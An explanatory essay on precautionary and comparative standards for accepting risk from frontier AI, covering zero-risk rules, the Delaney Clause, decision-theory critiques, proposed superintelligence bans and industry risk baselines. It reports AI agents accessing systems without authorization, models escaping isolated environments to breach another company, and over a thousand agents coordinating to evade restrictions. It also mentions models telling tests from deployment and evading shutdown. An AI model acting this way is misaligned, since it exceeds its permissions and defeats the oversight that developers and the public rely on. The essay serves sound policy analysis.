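# Precautionary and comparative standards for accepting risk from advanced AI

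## The decision to deploy and the two kinds of standard

Advanced AI systems can do serious harm, so before each new one is deployed, someone must decide whether the chance of harm is acceptable. This is usually a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, but it can also be a regulator with the legal power to block deployment. The proposed rules for this decision fall into two families. A precautionary standard restricts an activity because serious harm is credible, without waiting for proof that the harm will happen. One example is the precautionary principle of environmental law. The strictest version is the zero-risk standard, which forbids an activity if there is any chance of the specified harm. A comparative standard accepts a risk if it is no greater, or not much greater, than the risk of a stated alternative, such as the human work that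 the system would replace or an AI model already on the market.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) write in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the risks of frontier AI could largely stem from a few "go/no-go decisions", as risk managers call them, by the companies that build it. They add that a company that decides to go ahead necessarily accepts some level of risk, and give the example of a release that raises by 0.01% the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon by following the system's instructions.

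Developers can face a decision about whether to proceed at four stages, the earliest of which is training. Even before a model has customers, its weights (the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves) are worth stealing, and the model may already be acting through software tools. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, delayed the first phase of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. It wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment (the fit between a system's behaviour and what people intend), according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had paused training of its most advanced models in September after disclosing that some of its AI agents had accessed government websites without authorization, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over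 security concerns* (2026).

The next stage is internal use, when a company's own staff use the finished model. A model can cause harm before any customer uses it. CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that in the summer of 2026, two models OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and breached another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that his company delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

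Public release through a controlled service lets outsiders send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. The developer can screen requests and responses, and can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Anthropic recently held back new models at this stage too, because its misuse classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests) were not yet good enough. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it judged that the model did not stay reliably enough within the scope users had authorized.

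Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can copy the model, alter it and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reproduces OpenAI's July 2025 announcement that it was delaying such a release to run more safety tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cautions that checking on the day of release whether a model can do anything that existing tools cannot leaves open how much harm follows downstream.

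These questions are pressing in late 2026 because AI development has sped up while the law is still unsettled. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei has asked for legislation that would let authorities block training or deployment. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that observers expect US regulation to shift when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

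### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the baseline

In this field, risk means the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Koessler and colleagues define it this way, and so does *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), which takes its definition from the international guide on product safety rather than from a broader management standard that also counts opportunities as risks. The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths comes to one expected death, the same as one certain death. Not everyone considers these equally bad, which is one reason some risk limits specify likelihood and severity separately.

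Absolute risk is the total risk, not compared with anything else. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of a biology laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance of starting a global pandemic every month. That comes to about 11% over a year, and one can be appalled by the figure without knowing anything about other laboratories.

Marginal risk is a difference:

marginal risk = risk with the system − risk under the baseline

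The baseline is the alternative state of the world or system used for comparison. Developers' risk policies use quite different baselines, and the choice can turn a large marginal risk into a small one.

Comparative standards use the difference in risk, even though the total is what hurts people, mostly because the difference is easier to measure, as *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) notes. Suppose an agency wants software to help judge bids for contracts. Nobody may ever learn which bid was best, so nobody can say how often the officials or the software get it wrong. But the agency can give both the same bids and see whether the software is less consistent than the officials. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on this idea, for cases where the right answers arrive late, cost too much to obtain or cannot be known.

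The procedure is more laborious for misuse of AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts by estimating the risk without language models. The method breaks a scenario, such as a cyberattack, into parameters and estimates each from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement. It then estimates them again for attackers assisted by a language model. The difference between the two results is the marginal risk. This method doesn't transfer easily to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because that hazard doesn't exist without AI and so there is no baseline to start from. The marginal risk relative to a world without AI therefore equals the absolute risk, and the comparison doesn't make it easier to assess.

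### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

So far "risk" has meant any chance of harm. Decision theorists also use the word more narrowly, for cases where the odds are known. A gambler who bets on a single number at a European roulette wheel faces risk in this sense, because the chance of winning is known to be 1 in 37.

Uncertainty means that the possible outcomes are known but their odds are not. Someone who buys a used car with no service record knows that it might break down this winter, but no table gives the probability for that car, and two honest mechanics could give very different estimates.

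Under ignorance, the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. People who bought hairspray in the 1950s could have worried about fire or sore eyes, but not about the ozone layer, because no one yet knew that the propellant gases could damage it.

A single release decision can involve several kinds of uncertainty. Testers can get a close estimate of how often a fixed set of dangerous prompts gets past a filter by running the set ten thousand times and counting. They can't do the same for the chance that someone who gets past the filter will go on to build a working weapon, so they have to rely on judgment. Some harms are on nobody's list. Part of that ignorance is curable, because most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, as Ziosi and colleagues observe. They add that what a frontier model can do depends on the prompts, the tools and the other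 software around it, so even a diligent list will have gaps.

A rule that sets a numerical limit on risk assumes that someone can estimate the risk. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues judged estimates of AI risk still too unreliable to be the only basis for deployment decisions. They advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds (levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards) and to use risk limits to help set those thresholds.

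### How much risk, and who must prove it

People arguing about AI safety often conflate two separate questions. One is how much risk the rule allows. It may allow none, risk up to a ceiling (an absolute limit that applies whatever a comparison shows), or as much risk as some baseline, perhaps with a margin on top. Ceilings are routine in older industries. US aviation guidance, as Koessler and colleagues report, limits the probability of failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, the number alone doesn't determine whether the risk is acceptable.

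The other question is who must prove what before deployment. This burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence about a system, because the system will not be deployed if the developer bears the burden but will be if the objectors do.

A developer asked to prove that a system is safe may take this as a demand to prove that nothing can go wrong. Multiplying severity by probability to assess risk makes the confusion worse. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use), notes that if a deployment had even a negligible chance of causing existential catastrophe, the severity in an ordinary risk assessment would appear to be infinite. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the deployment would exceed any limit on acceptable risk unless the developer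 could show that catastrophe was impossible. The paper also notes that established safety practice allows an owner to deploy despite remaining risk if the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

A little statistics shows how far apart the two demands are. If a test runs *n* times without a failure, and the runs are independent and resemble real use, then one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To show a rate under 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 clean runs. That is strict and expensive, but it can be done. To show a rate of zero would take infinitely many. (The condition about real use is a serious one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from deployment. And nobody can run a civilization 300,000 times to count the catastrophes.)

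Amodei wants the law to require a good deal of proof from developers, but not zero risk. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that risks can never fall "to precisely zero", though good choices can make them very small. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), his proposals would require developers to assess risks when they start to train a new frontier model, when they start to use it internally and when they release it. A government body or a licensed third party would test and audit.

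Many real positions say who is responsible for showing or judging that a model is safe, but not how much risk is acceptable. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it said that the model had missed the company's bar, and it promised to resume the model's paused training only once it was confident of additional safeguards. That puts the burden on the developer but gives no figure for acceptable risk. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, said that the companies themselves should manage any safety risks, which makes them the judges without setting a level of risk they must meet. Even a rule that sets a level and assigns the burden needs someone to judge the evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but asks who would audit them and who would decide whether they are good enough, since a company that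 wanted to game such a report probably could.

The form of the proof doesn't set the level either. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) works through a safety case for AI-assisted evaluation of tenders that contains both a comparative argument and a threshold argument. On 200 synthetic cases, a human working with the AI was inconsistent 0.2% less often than two humans working together. A gap that small on so few cases is hard to tell from no gap, so the result is weak evidence that the new arrangement is slightly better. Whether it supports "no worse" depends on how large a decline would have counted as worse, which is part of setting the level.

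### One release under three rules

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe from all existing sources is 50 in 100,000, and releasing a new model would raise it to 55 in 100,000. The absolute risk after release would be 55 in 100,000, and the marginal risk would be 5 in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the release would add 50 expected deaths a year.

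A zero-risk rule forbids the release because the release adds some risk. A ceiling of 1 in 100,000 also forbids it, whether the ceiling applies to the total risk or only to what the release adds. The rule should still specify which, because the total in this example is already over the ceiling, so a ceiling on the total would forbid even a model that added no risk. A comparative rule that allows risk to rise by up to one tenth permits the release, which adds 5 to the existing 50 and so exactly reaches the limit.

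The facts are the same in each case and only the permitted level differs. The comparative verdict also depends heavily on the existing risk. If that risk had been 500 in 100,000, the same rule would have allowed an addition of 50, ten times as much, only because the world was already more dangerous. A limit in percentage points, the form Koessler and colleagues use to illustrate a risk threshold, would stay the same whatever the existing risk.

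Who bears the burden of proof can also decide whether a model is released. Suppose the baseline risk is still 50 in 100,000, but analysts can only place the risk after release somewhere between 51 and 90. Under the rule that allows a rise of one tenth, the limit is still 55. If the developer must show that the risk stays within the limit, it fails and the model is not released. If the objectors must show that the risk exceeds the limit, they fail too, and the model is released. Under a ceiling of 100 in 100,000 on the total risk, the developer can meet the burden of proof because even the worst estimate is below the ceiling, although everyone involved agrees that the release makes the catastrophe more likely.

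## Precautionary standards, from zero risk to proportionate caution

Critics of precaution often target the zero-risk standard, which is the easiest version to attack. Most precautionary rules that governments have signed are milder, so an argument that refutes the zero-risk standard may not apply to them.

### Damage, knowledge and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson (2002), in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle*, found that the principle's many versions share one structure. A damage condition specifies which harms count, a knowledge condition specifies how good the evidence for the harm must be, and the rule prescribes a remedy when an activity meets both. Per Sandin (1999), in *Dimensions of the Precautionary Principle*, had already divided the official texts into a threat, its uncertainty, an action and a command. The command is worth separating from the action because some texts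 order governments to act, while others only rule out one excuse for not acting.

| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-risk rule | Any chance of the specified harm, however small | A bare possibility or, in practice, one positive finding | Prohibition |
| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Threats of harm to health or the environment, with no minimum severity | Some links between cause and effect may remain unproven | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the activity's proponent |
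| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Governments may not cite the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |

The Rio text came out of the United Nations conference on environment and development. Scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote the Wingspread text at a meeting in Wisconsin. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, discusses both texts in a post on AI and describes the reversed burden of proof as the most controversial part of the principle. Its example is a company that wants to build a plant near a fragile habitat. Under the older approach, regulators had to show a meaningful danger before they could step in, whereas Wingspread requires the company to make the case for its plant.

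Wingspread doesn't specify what the company has to prove. Requiring proof that no harm can occur would make it a zero-risk rule, while requiring proof that harm is unlikely enough would make it something like ordinary licensing. American drug approval works in the second way, since a chemotherapy drug, for example, doesn't have to be harmless. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, treats drug approval as a model case of precaution, in which the manufacturer must test the drug in the laboratory and then on people, show that it meets acceptable safety standards, and keep monitoring it after it goes on sale.

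The Rio Declaration requires much less. A government with reason to fear serious damage may still decline to act because the measure costs too much or wouldn't work, but it can't give a lack of certainty as its reason for waiting. Even severe critics of precaution tend to accept this version, and some complain that it is too weak to settle anything.

### The Delaney Clause

American food law has contained a zero-risk rule since 1958, when Congressman James Delaney of New York secured its place in the Food Additives Amendment. Congress added a matching clause for colourings in 1960. The 1958 clause bars regulators from treating an additive as safe if it is "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal", or if other appropriate tests show that it causes cancer. The damage condition is cancer alone, the knowledge condition is a positive finding in people or animals, and the remedy is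 exclusion, regardless of how many people would fall ill.

So even this rule doesn't apply to a bare possibility, because someone has to find the cancer first. But it has no exception for trivial risks, which lawyers call a *de minimis* exception. In 1986 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to read one into the clause so that it could approve two dyes for cosmetics and other external uses. The agency estimated the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19.

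Both risks look negligible, but the second is about two thousand times the first. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans at the time had faced these risks, the expected number of lifetime cancers would have been about 0.01 from the first and 27 from the second. (The FDA's figures were upper estimates, and not everyone would have been exposed to the dyes.) A risk can be trivial for each user and still cause a couple of dozen cancers, so anyone who writes a *de minimis* exception has to decide whether to measure risk per person or across the population.

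In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the risks were tiny. It noted that spending about 17 hours a year in Denver instead of Washington carries a one-in-a-million lifetime cancer risk, because cosmic radiation is stronger in Denver. The court still refused the exception because Congress had written the clause to leave the agency no discretion. The judges also recognized that the clause could make people less safe. Because the law required zero risk only for cancer, a manufacturer barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a one-in-20-million risk could legally switch to a poisonous one with a one-in-10-million risk.

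The clause caused the same trouble with pesticides, on a larger scale. In 1987 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reported that the clause was keeping newer, safer pesticides off the market while older, riskier ones stayed in use. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result". That standard is still demanding, but regulators can express it as a number, and for cancer they have generally used a lifetime risk of around one in a million. Congress had also intervened earlier, when the FDA moved in 1977 to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and legislators suspended the ban.

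The clause still governs colourings. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its authorization of Red No. 3 in food and swallowed medicines because male rats given high doses had developed tumours. The clause required the withdrawal, although the agency said that the hormonal mechanism behind those tumours does not occur in humans and that people typically consume far less of the dye than the rats did. The FDA gave food manufacturers until January 2027 to comply.

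The zero-risk rule has a better record than its reputation suggests. It is easy to administer and hard to lobby against, and people lose little when the banned product is a dye. It gave way where people wanted the banned product or where the substitutes were worse. Anyone arguing for a zero-risk rule on AI therefore has to explain what people would lose and what they would use instead.

### Sunstein's objection and Steel's reply

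The appeals court's point about the two dyes is a small case of an objection that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later made general, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005). It runs as follows:

1. A strong precautionary rule forbids any option that carries a threat of serious harm, even if nobody has proved the threat.
2. Every option carries such a threat, including the precaution itself and including doing nothing.
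3. The rule therefore forbids every option.
4. Since the decision-maker has to take one of them, the rule gives no guidance.

Long drug trials, for example, protect patients from undiscovered side effects, but some patients die because they cannot get the drug in the meantime.

The first premise describes Wingspread fairly well but not Rio, which forbids no option. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, whose truth depends on the knowledge condition. If a bare possibility of harm is enough, the premise is nearly always true, because one can imagine almost any policy ending in disaster. Manson made this point against rules that respond to merely possible catastrophes. If the rule instead responds only to harms with a plausible mechanism and some supporting evidence, the second premise becomes a factual claim about particular cases, and it is often false. Taking lead out of petrol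 cost refiners money, and the substitutes raised concerns of their own, mainly about benzene, but nobody had comparable evidence that unleaded petrol would damage the brains of a generation of children.

Sunstein also explains why people feel guided by a rule that, on his account, gives no guidance. As Ethics Unwrapped summarizes it, people are suspicious of new technology because they assume that natural things are safer, and they feel losses more keenly than gains they never receive. This may well be true. It explains how someone could overlook the risks of a precaution, but it doesn't show that those risks are as large as the ones the precaution prevents. And Sunstein himself considers cases especially difficult when a product has large benefits, the bad outcome is catastrophic and nobody can specify its probability. Ethics Unwrapped describes AI as such a case.

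Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) that a usable rule has to be proportional, and he divides proportionality into two tests. Consistency requires that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass.

To apply the tests, a regulator first fixes a level of harm and a level of evidence, say "catastrophe" and "a scientifically plausible mechanism". Unchecked global warming meets both. The regulator then applies the same levels to the proposed remedy. A gradually rising carbon tax has costs, but no plausible mechanism leads from it to catastrophe, so the rule recommends it. An overnight ban on all fossil fuels would fail, because people would starve. The scale of a remedy therefore matters as much as its kind. By the same reasoning, a six-week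 delay to an AI model could pass where a thirty-year ban fails, or both could pass, depending on the evidence that waiting is itself catastrophic.

Steel's reply answers the paralysis argument, but it requires two concessions. He accepts that the harms of a precaution count, so an appeal to safety alone can't settle a decision. He also accepts that the principle alone doesn't fix the levels of harm and evidence. When the activity and the remedy both meet a given pair of levels, the regulator can't use that version of the rule to choose between them, and must find another remedy or another version. An opponent could object that a regulator who may adjust the levels can do so until they support the answer the regulator prefers. The consistency test limits this somewhat, because a regulator who requires stronger evidence for one threat must require it for the competing threat too. The efficiency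 test compares the downsides of alternatives, which brings Steel fairly close to the comparative standards, though he doesn't ask for a probability for every outcome.

Other defenders narrow the principle. Stephen Gardiner applies it only when it is reasonable to use maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, and Nassim Taleb and his co-authors apply it only to threats of ruin.

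### Peterson's theorem

The philosopher Martin Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, attacks precaution without claiming that every option is dangerous. He treats it as a rule for ranking options and asks whether it can stand beside other rules that most decision theorists accept. In outline, the first of his two theorems concerns four demands:

- **Precaution.** If two options can end in equally bad fatal outcomes, prefer the one that is less likely to.
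- **Dominance.** If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not rank it lower.
- **Trade-off** (Peterson calls it "Archimedes"). If an option gets worse in its non-fatal outcomes, some reduction in its chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for that.
- **Ordering.** Any two options can be ranked, the ranking has no circles, and no option is both better than another and exactly as good.

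An invented medical example shows how these demands conflict. Treatment A completely cures 98 patients in 100 and kills two. Treatment B also kills two in 100, but leaves the survivors with a limp. A is plainly better, as dominance would suggest. Under the trade-off demand, B would be exactly as good as A at some lower death rate, say one in 100. But at that rate B is less likely to kill than A, so under the precaution demand it is strictly better. B cannot be both exactly as good as A and strictly better, and the same contradiction arises at any death rate below two in 100.

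The first and third demands conflict. The precaution demand lets no ordinary benefit outweigh even the smallest rise in the chance of death, while the trade-off demand requires that there always be a rate of exchange between the two. Someone who accepts the precaution demand must prefer B to A even if B's death rate is only one in a trillion lower, and few people choose their medical treatment that way.

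*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) accepts the logic of Peterson's argument but disputes its premises. Boyer-Kassem argues that Peterson's treatment of uncertainty isn't general enough, which matters because people invoke the principle when they know little about the likelihoods. He also rejects the trade-off demand, because a person may think that deaths and ordinary benefits have no common measure, in which case no exact compensation exists. His third objection, which seems the strongest, is that Peterson's precaution demand doesn't capture the principle in the treaties. The Rio Declaration refers to cost-effective measures against serious damage and doesn't require governments to minimize the chance of death regardless of cost. Boyer-Kassem conjectures that a coherent precautionary decision rule is possible but doesn't construct one. Peterson leaves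 room for precaution as a guide to what one should believe or to who should bear the burden of proof.

The theorem therefore seriously weakens the case for a rule that ranks avoiding catastrophe above everything else, however small the difference in probability, but it doesn't affect a rule that applies only above some level of harm and evidence and then weighs the drawbacks of precautions.

### What the AI proposals ask for

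In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Under the statement, nobody should develop superintelligence (AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks) until scientists broadly agree that developers will do so "safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

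*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reproduces the statement's preamble, which lists harms ranging from people becoming economically obsolete, through the loss of civil liberties and control, to national security risks and possibly human extinction. This broad damage condition mixes harms that a society might recover from with one that it couldn't. As evidence, the preamble cites the concerns that the companies' plans have raised. It gives no probability for the harms and sets no minimum probability. The statement's real knowledge condition is for lifting the ban, which lasts until scientists broadly agree.

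This falls short of a zero-risk rule, because a broad consensus need not be unanimous and scientists can agree that an activity such as flying is safe while knowing that some people will die. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Other signatories want more. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, spoke of finding out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which comes close to zero risk. The statement's wording is loose enough to be compatible with both positions. Its requirement for public buy-in is not a test of risk, since the prohibition would stay in place if the public said no, even for a system that every scientist considered safe. The institute's US poll found 64% in favour of waiting for scientific agreement that superintelligence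 is safe and controllable, so at present the public condition also points towards delay.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is longer and stricter. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. It combines two rules that are best read separately.

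The first is a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines this as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Models already on sale arguably fit that earlier definition, so the change of wording matters a great deal.

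The second part of the definition names a harm, but the first names only an ability, which stands in for the harm much as a tumour in a rat stands in for cancer in a person. Once a system has the ability, the ban applies whatever evidence its maker has about how it behaves. In that respect the ban goes further than a zero-risk rule, since a developer who proved that the chance of harm was zero would still break the law. The bill also covers warning signs, which HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* lists as evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, improving the design of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI.

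The second rule is a temporary pause on "advanced" AI, which the bill defines as any system trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems or deploy unreleased ones. Taken literally, that would also stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw, so the pause would carry its own risk. It would end when the department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter from the department, and each advanced model would need approval before deployment. This approval requirement reverses the burden of proof but does not set an acceptable level of risk. The department would have to choose that level, which could be well above zero.

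People who recklessly break certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their right to operate. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could also order a dangerous system to be taken off the internet or disabled.

As evidence, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had hacked into other companies' systems. At OpenAI, more than 1,000 AI agents got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to get round the company's restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The release also says that people have used AI to create new viruses. These incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of their current models, and they easily meet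 Rio's knowledge condition for serious damage. They don't establish that AI could destroy humanity. That claim is an extrapolation, though a precautionary rule may allow it.

Not all of the bill's supporters rely on precaution, either. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." This is a precautionary argument, and it doesn't require a probability estimate. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current course. Anyone who believes that hardly needs a precautionary principle, because weighing the harms against the benefits in the ordinary way would also support a ban.

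### The case against precaution for AI

The critics differ in how much caution they would accept. President Trump rejects restraint on principle. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told the UN General Assembly the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". He fears that restraint would stifle growth. His administration's executive order on AI rules out mandatory licensing before release, though The Standard notes that it includes some national security measures.

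In its report, AEI argues that regulators built their precautionary frameworks for older "big data" systems and that these frameworks suit large language models badly. It warns of distorted priorities, protectionism and lost innovation, and prefers case-based regulation of particular applications. This approach differs from precaution less than AEI suggests, because the EU's AI Act, which AEI counts as precautionary, already sorts applications by risk, with strict testing for some and light disclosure duties for others. Rules for applications also come too late to prevent harm that arises during training or internal testing, which is when OpenAI's agents did their damage in the summer of 2026.

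Ethics Unwrapped doubts that AI meets the knowledge condition, because experts disagree so strongly. This sets the bar oddly high, since the principle exists for cases in which experts disagree and would be useless if it applied only after they had settled the matter. The post appeared soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model in early 2025, well before the incidents that Sanders cites. It does eventually allow that "better safe than sorry" is not bad advice when experts use the word "apocalypse".

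Dario Amodei of Anthropic makes the most detailed case against a ban. According to Common Dreams, he wrote on 30 November 2026 that a stop or pause is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wants other precautions instead, including compulsory assessments, outside tests and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

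His first reason is itself precautionary, because it counts a credible but unproven catastrophe, in which an authoritarian state builds superintelligence first, against the ban. This is Sunstein's second premise applied to AI, and Steel's consistency test is the right way to examine it. Anyone who accepts the authoritarian scenario because its mechanism is plausible has to accept loss of control on the same terms. Sanders and Casar's bill offers a partial answer. It would commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence from being built anywhere. Whether other states would agree is a factual question that neither side has settled.

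If both threats pass, the choice depends on efficiency, and Amodei's package is clearly less burdensome than a ban, but it is a candidate only if it works. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that it won't, because scientists and regulators don't know how to determine reliably what dangers a given model will pose, so companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". If they are right, regulators judging models one at a time cannot tell the safe ones from the dangerous ones, and a cruder trigger such as computing power or general ability starts to look reasonable, even though it would also catch harmless systems. If testing is better than they think, the same trigger would repeat the mistake of the Delaney Clause by restricting harmless systems unnecessarily.

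Amodei adds in parentheses that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. This is also a precautionary rule, with the most severe remedy, but it is triggered when Anthropic, the company that would have to stop, changes its mind.

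## Comparative standards: no worse than what is already accepted

A comparative standard turns the kind of comparison in Steel's efficiency test into the whole decision. In its simplest form, a decision-maker accepts a new system if

R_new − R_base ≤ δ

The left side is the marginal risk, and δ (delta) is the margin. A margin of zero means "no worse". A positive margin allows the new system to be slightly worse, perhaps because it is much cheaper or because no study could rule out a tiny difference. A negative margin means the new system must be safer.

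People also state the margin as a ratio, R_new / R_base ≤ 1 + m, so m = 0.2 allows a 20% rise. The two forms can give different results. Suppose one rule allows at most 100 extra deaths per million users and another allows at most a 10% rise. A component that raises deaths from 1 to 3 per million passes the first rule but fails the second, because it triples the risk. A surgical robot that raises deaths in a dangerous operation from 100,000 to 105,000 per million passes the second rule, because the rise is 5%, but fails the first, because it adds 5,000 deaths per million.

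The risk difference shows how many more people will be hurt, which is usually what matters when deciding whether to deploy. The risk ratio is often better for applying evidence from one population to another, since a treatment that cuts deaths by a fifth in one hospital may well cut them by about the same fraction in a hospital with sicker patients. The ratio is undefined when the baseline risk is zero, as it is for a hazard that the new system introduces.

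Risk also has several parts, and a system can improve one while worsening another. In *MARIA*, Chen and colleagues say that one system dominates another only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. If an AI reviewer is faster than a human but easier to trick with hidden text, neither dominates the other. *MARIA* marks such a pair as incomparable, and someone then has to decide how much each dimension matters.

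### Rules from older industries

The engineer Chauncey Starr started the modern discussion in 1969 with *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, an article in *Science*. He assumed that a society arrives by trial and error at a roughly acceptable balance between a technology's risks and its benefits, so that accident statistics show what risks people will accept. He compared deaths per hour of exposure in activities such as driving, flying and hunting with rough estimates of their benefit in dollars. He concluded that people accept about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with the same benefit. Accepted risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so that people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He proposed the death rate from disease, about one death per million person-hours, as a general yardstick.

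Regulators later wrote comparisons of this kind into rules:

| Rule | Baseline | Margin | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMAB (French railways) | A comparable transport system already in service | None | Whatever the existing system's safety record implies |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (German railways) | The lowest death rate at any age, that of children from 5 to 15, about 2 in 10,000 a year | One twentieth of the baseline | 1 death in 100,000 people a year |
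| US nuclear safety goal, prompt deaths (1986) | All other accident risks that Americans generally face | 0.1% of the baseline | About 5 in 10 million a year for someone living near a plant |
| US nuclear safety goal, cancer deaths (1986) | Cancer deaths from all other causes | 0.1% of the baseline | About 2 in a million a year for people living near a plant |

GAMAB stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "at least as good overall". The comparison is of overall risk, so an operator can trade one danger against another. For example, an automated metro line can add a risk of software faults if its platform doors remove a larger risk of people falling onto the track.

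GAMAB compares a system with the one it replaces, and a passenger on the new train no longer faces the risk of the old one. The German and American rules compare a new risk with risks that remain. Someone who lives beside a reactor can still die in a car crash, so the reactor adds to their total risk, which is why the rules allow only a small fraction of the existing risk to be added. The German rule assumes that a person is exposed to about twenty technical systems, and if each used its full allowance, they would together double a child's risk of death. These rules work more like limits on added risk, calculated from existing risks. The American regulator also compares nuclear power with its substitutes. Its policy is that the risk to society from nuclear plants should be comparable to or lower than that from other viable ways of generating electricity.

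AI developers use both kinds of comparison. A company uses the GAMAB comparison when it says its software makes fewer errors than the clerks it replaces. If it says its model adds little to the existing danger of a biological attack, it is using the same kind of comparison as the nuclear goals, and it should explain how small an increase has to be to count as "little".

### Non-inferiority trials

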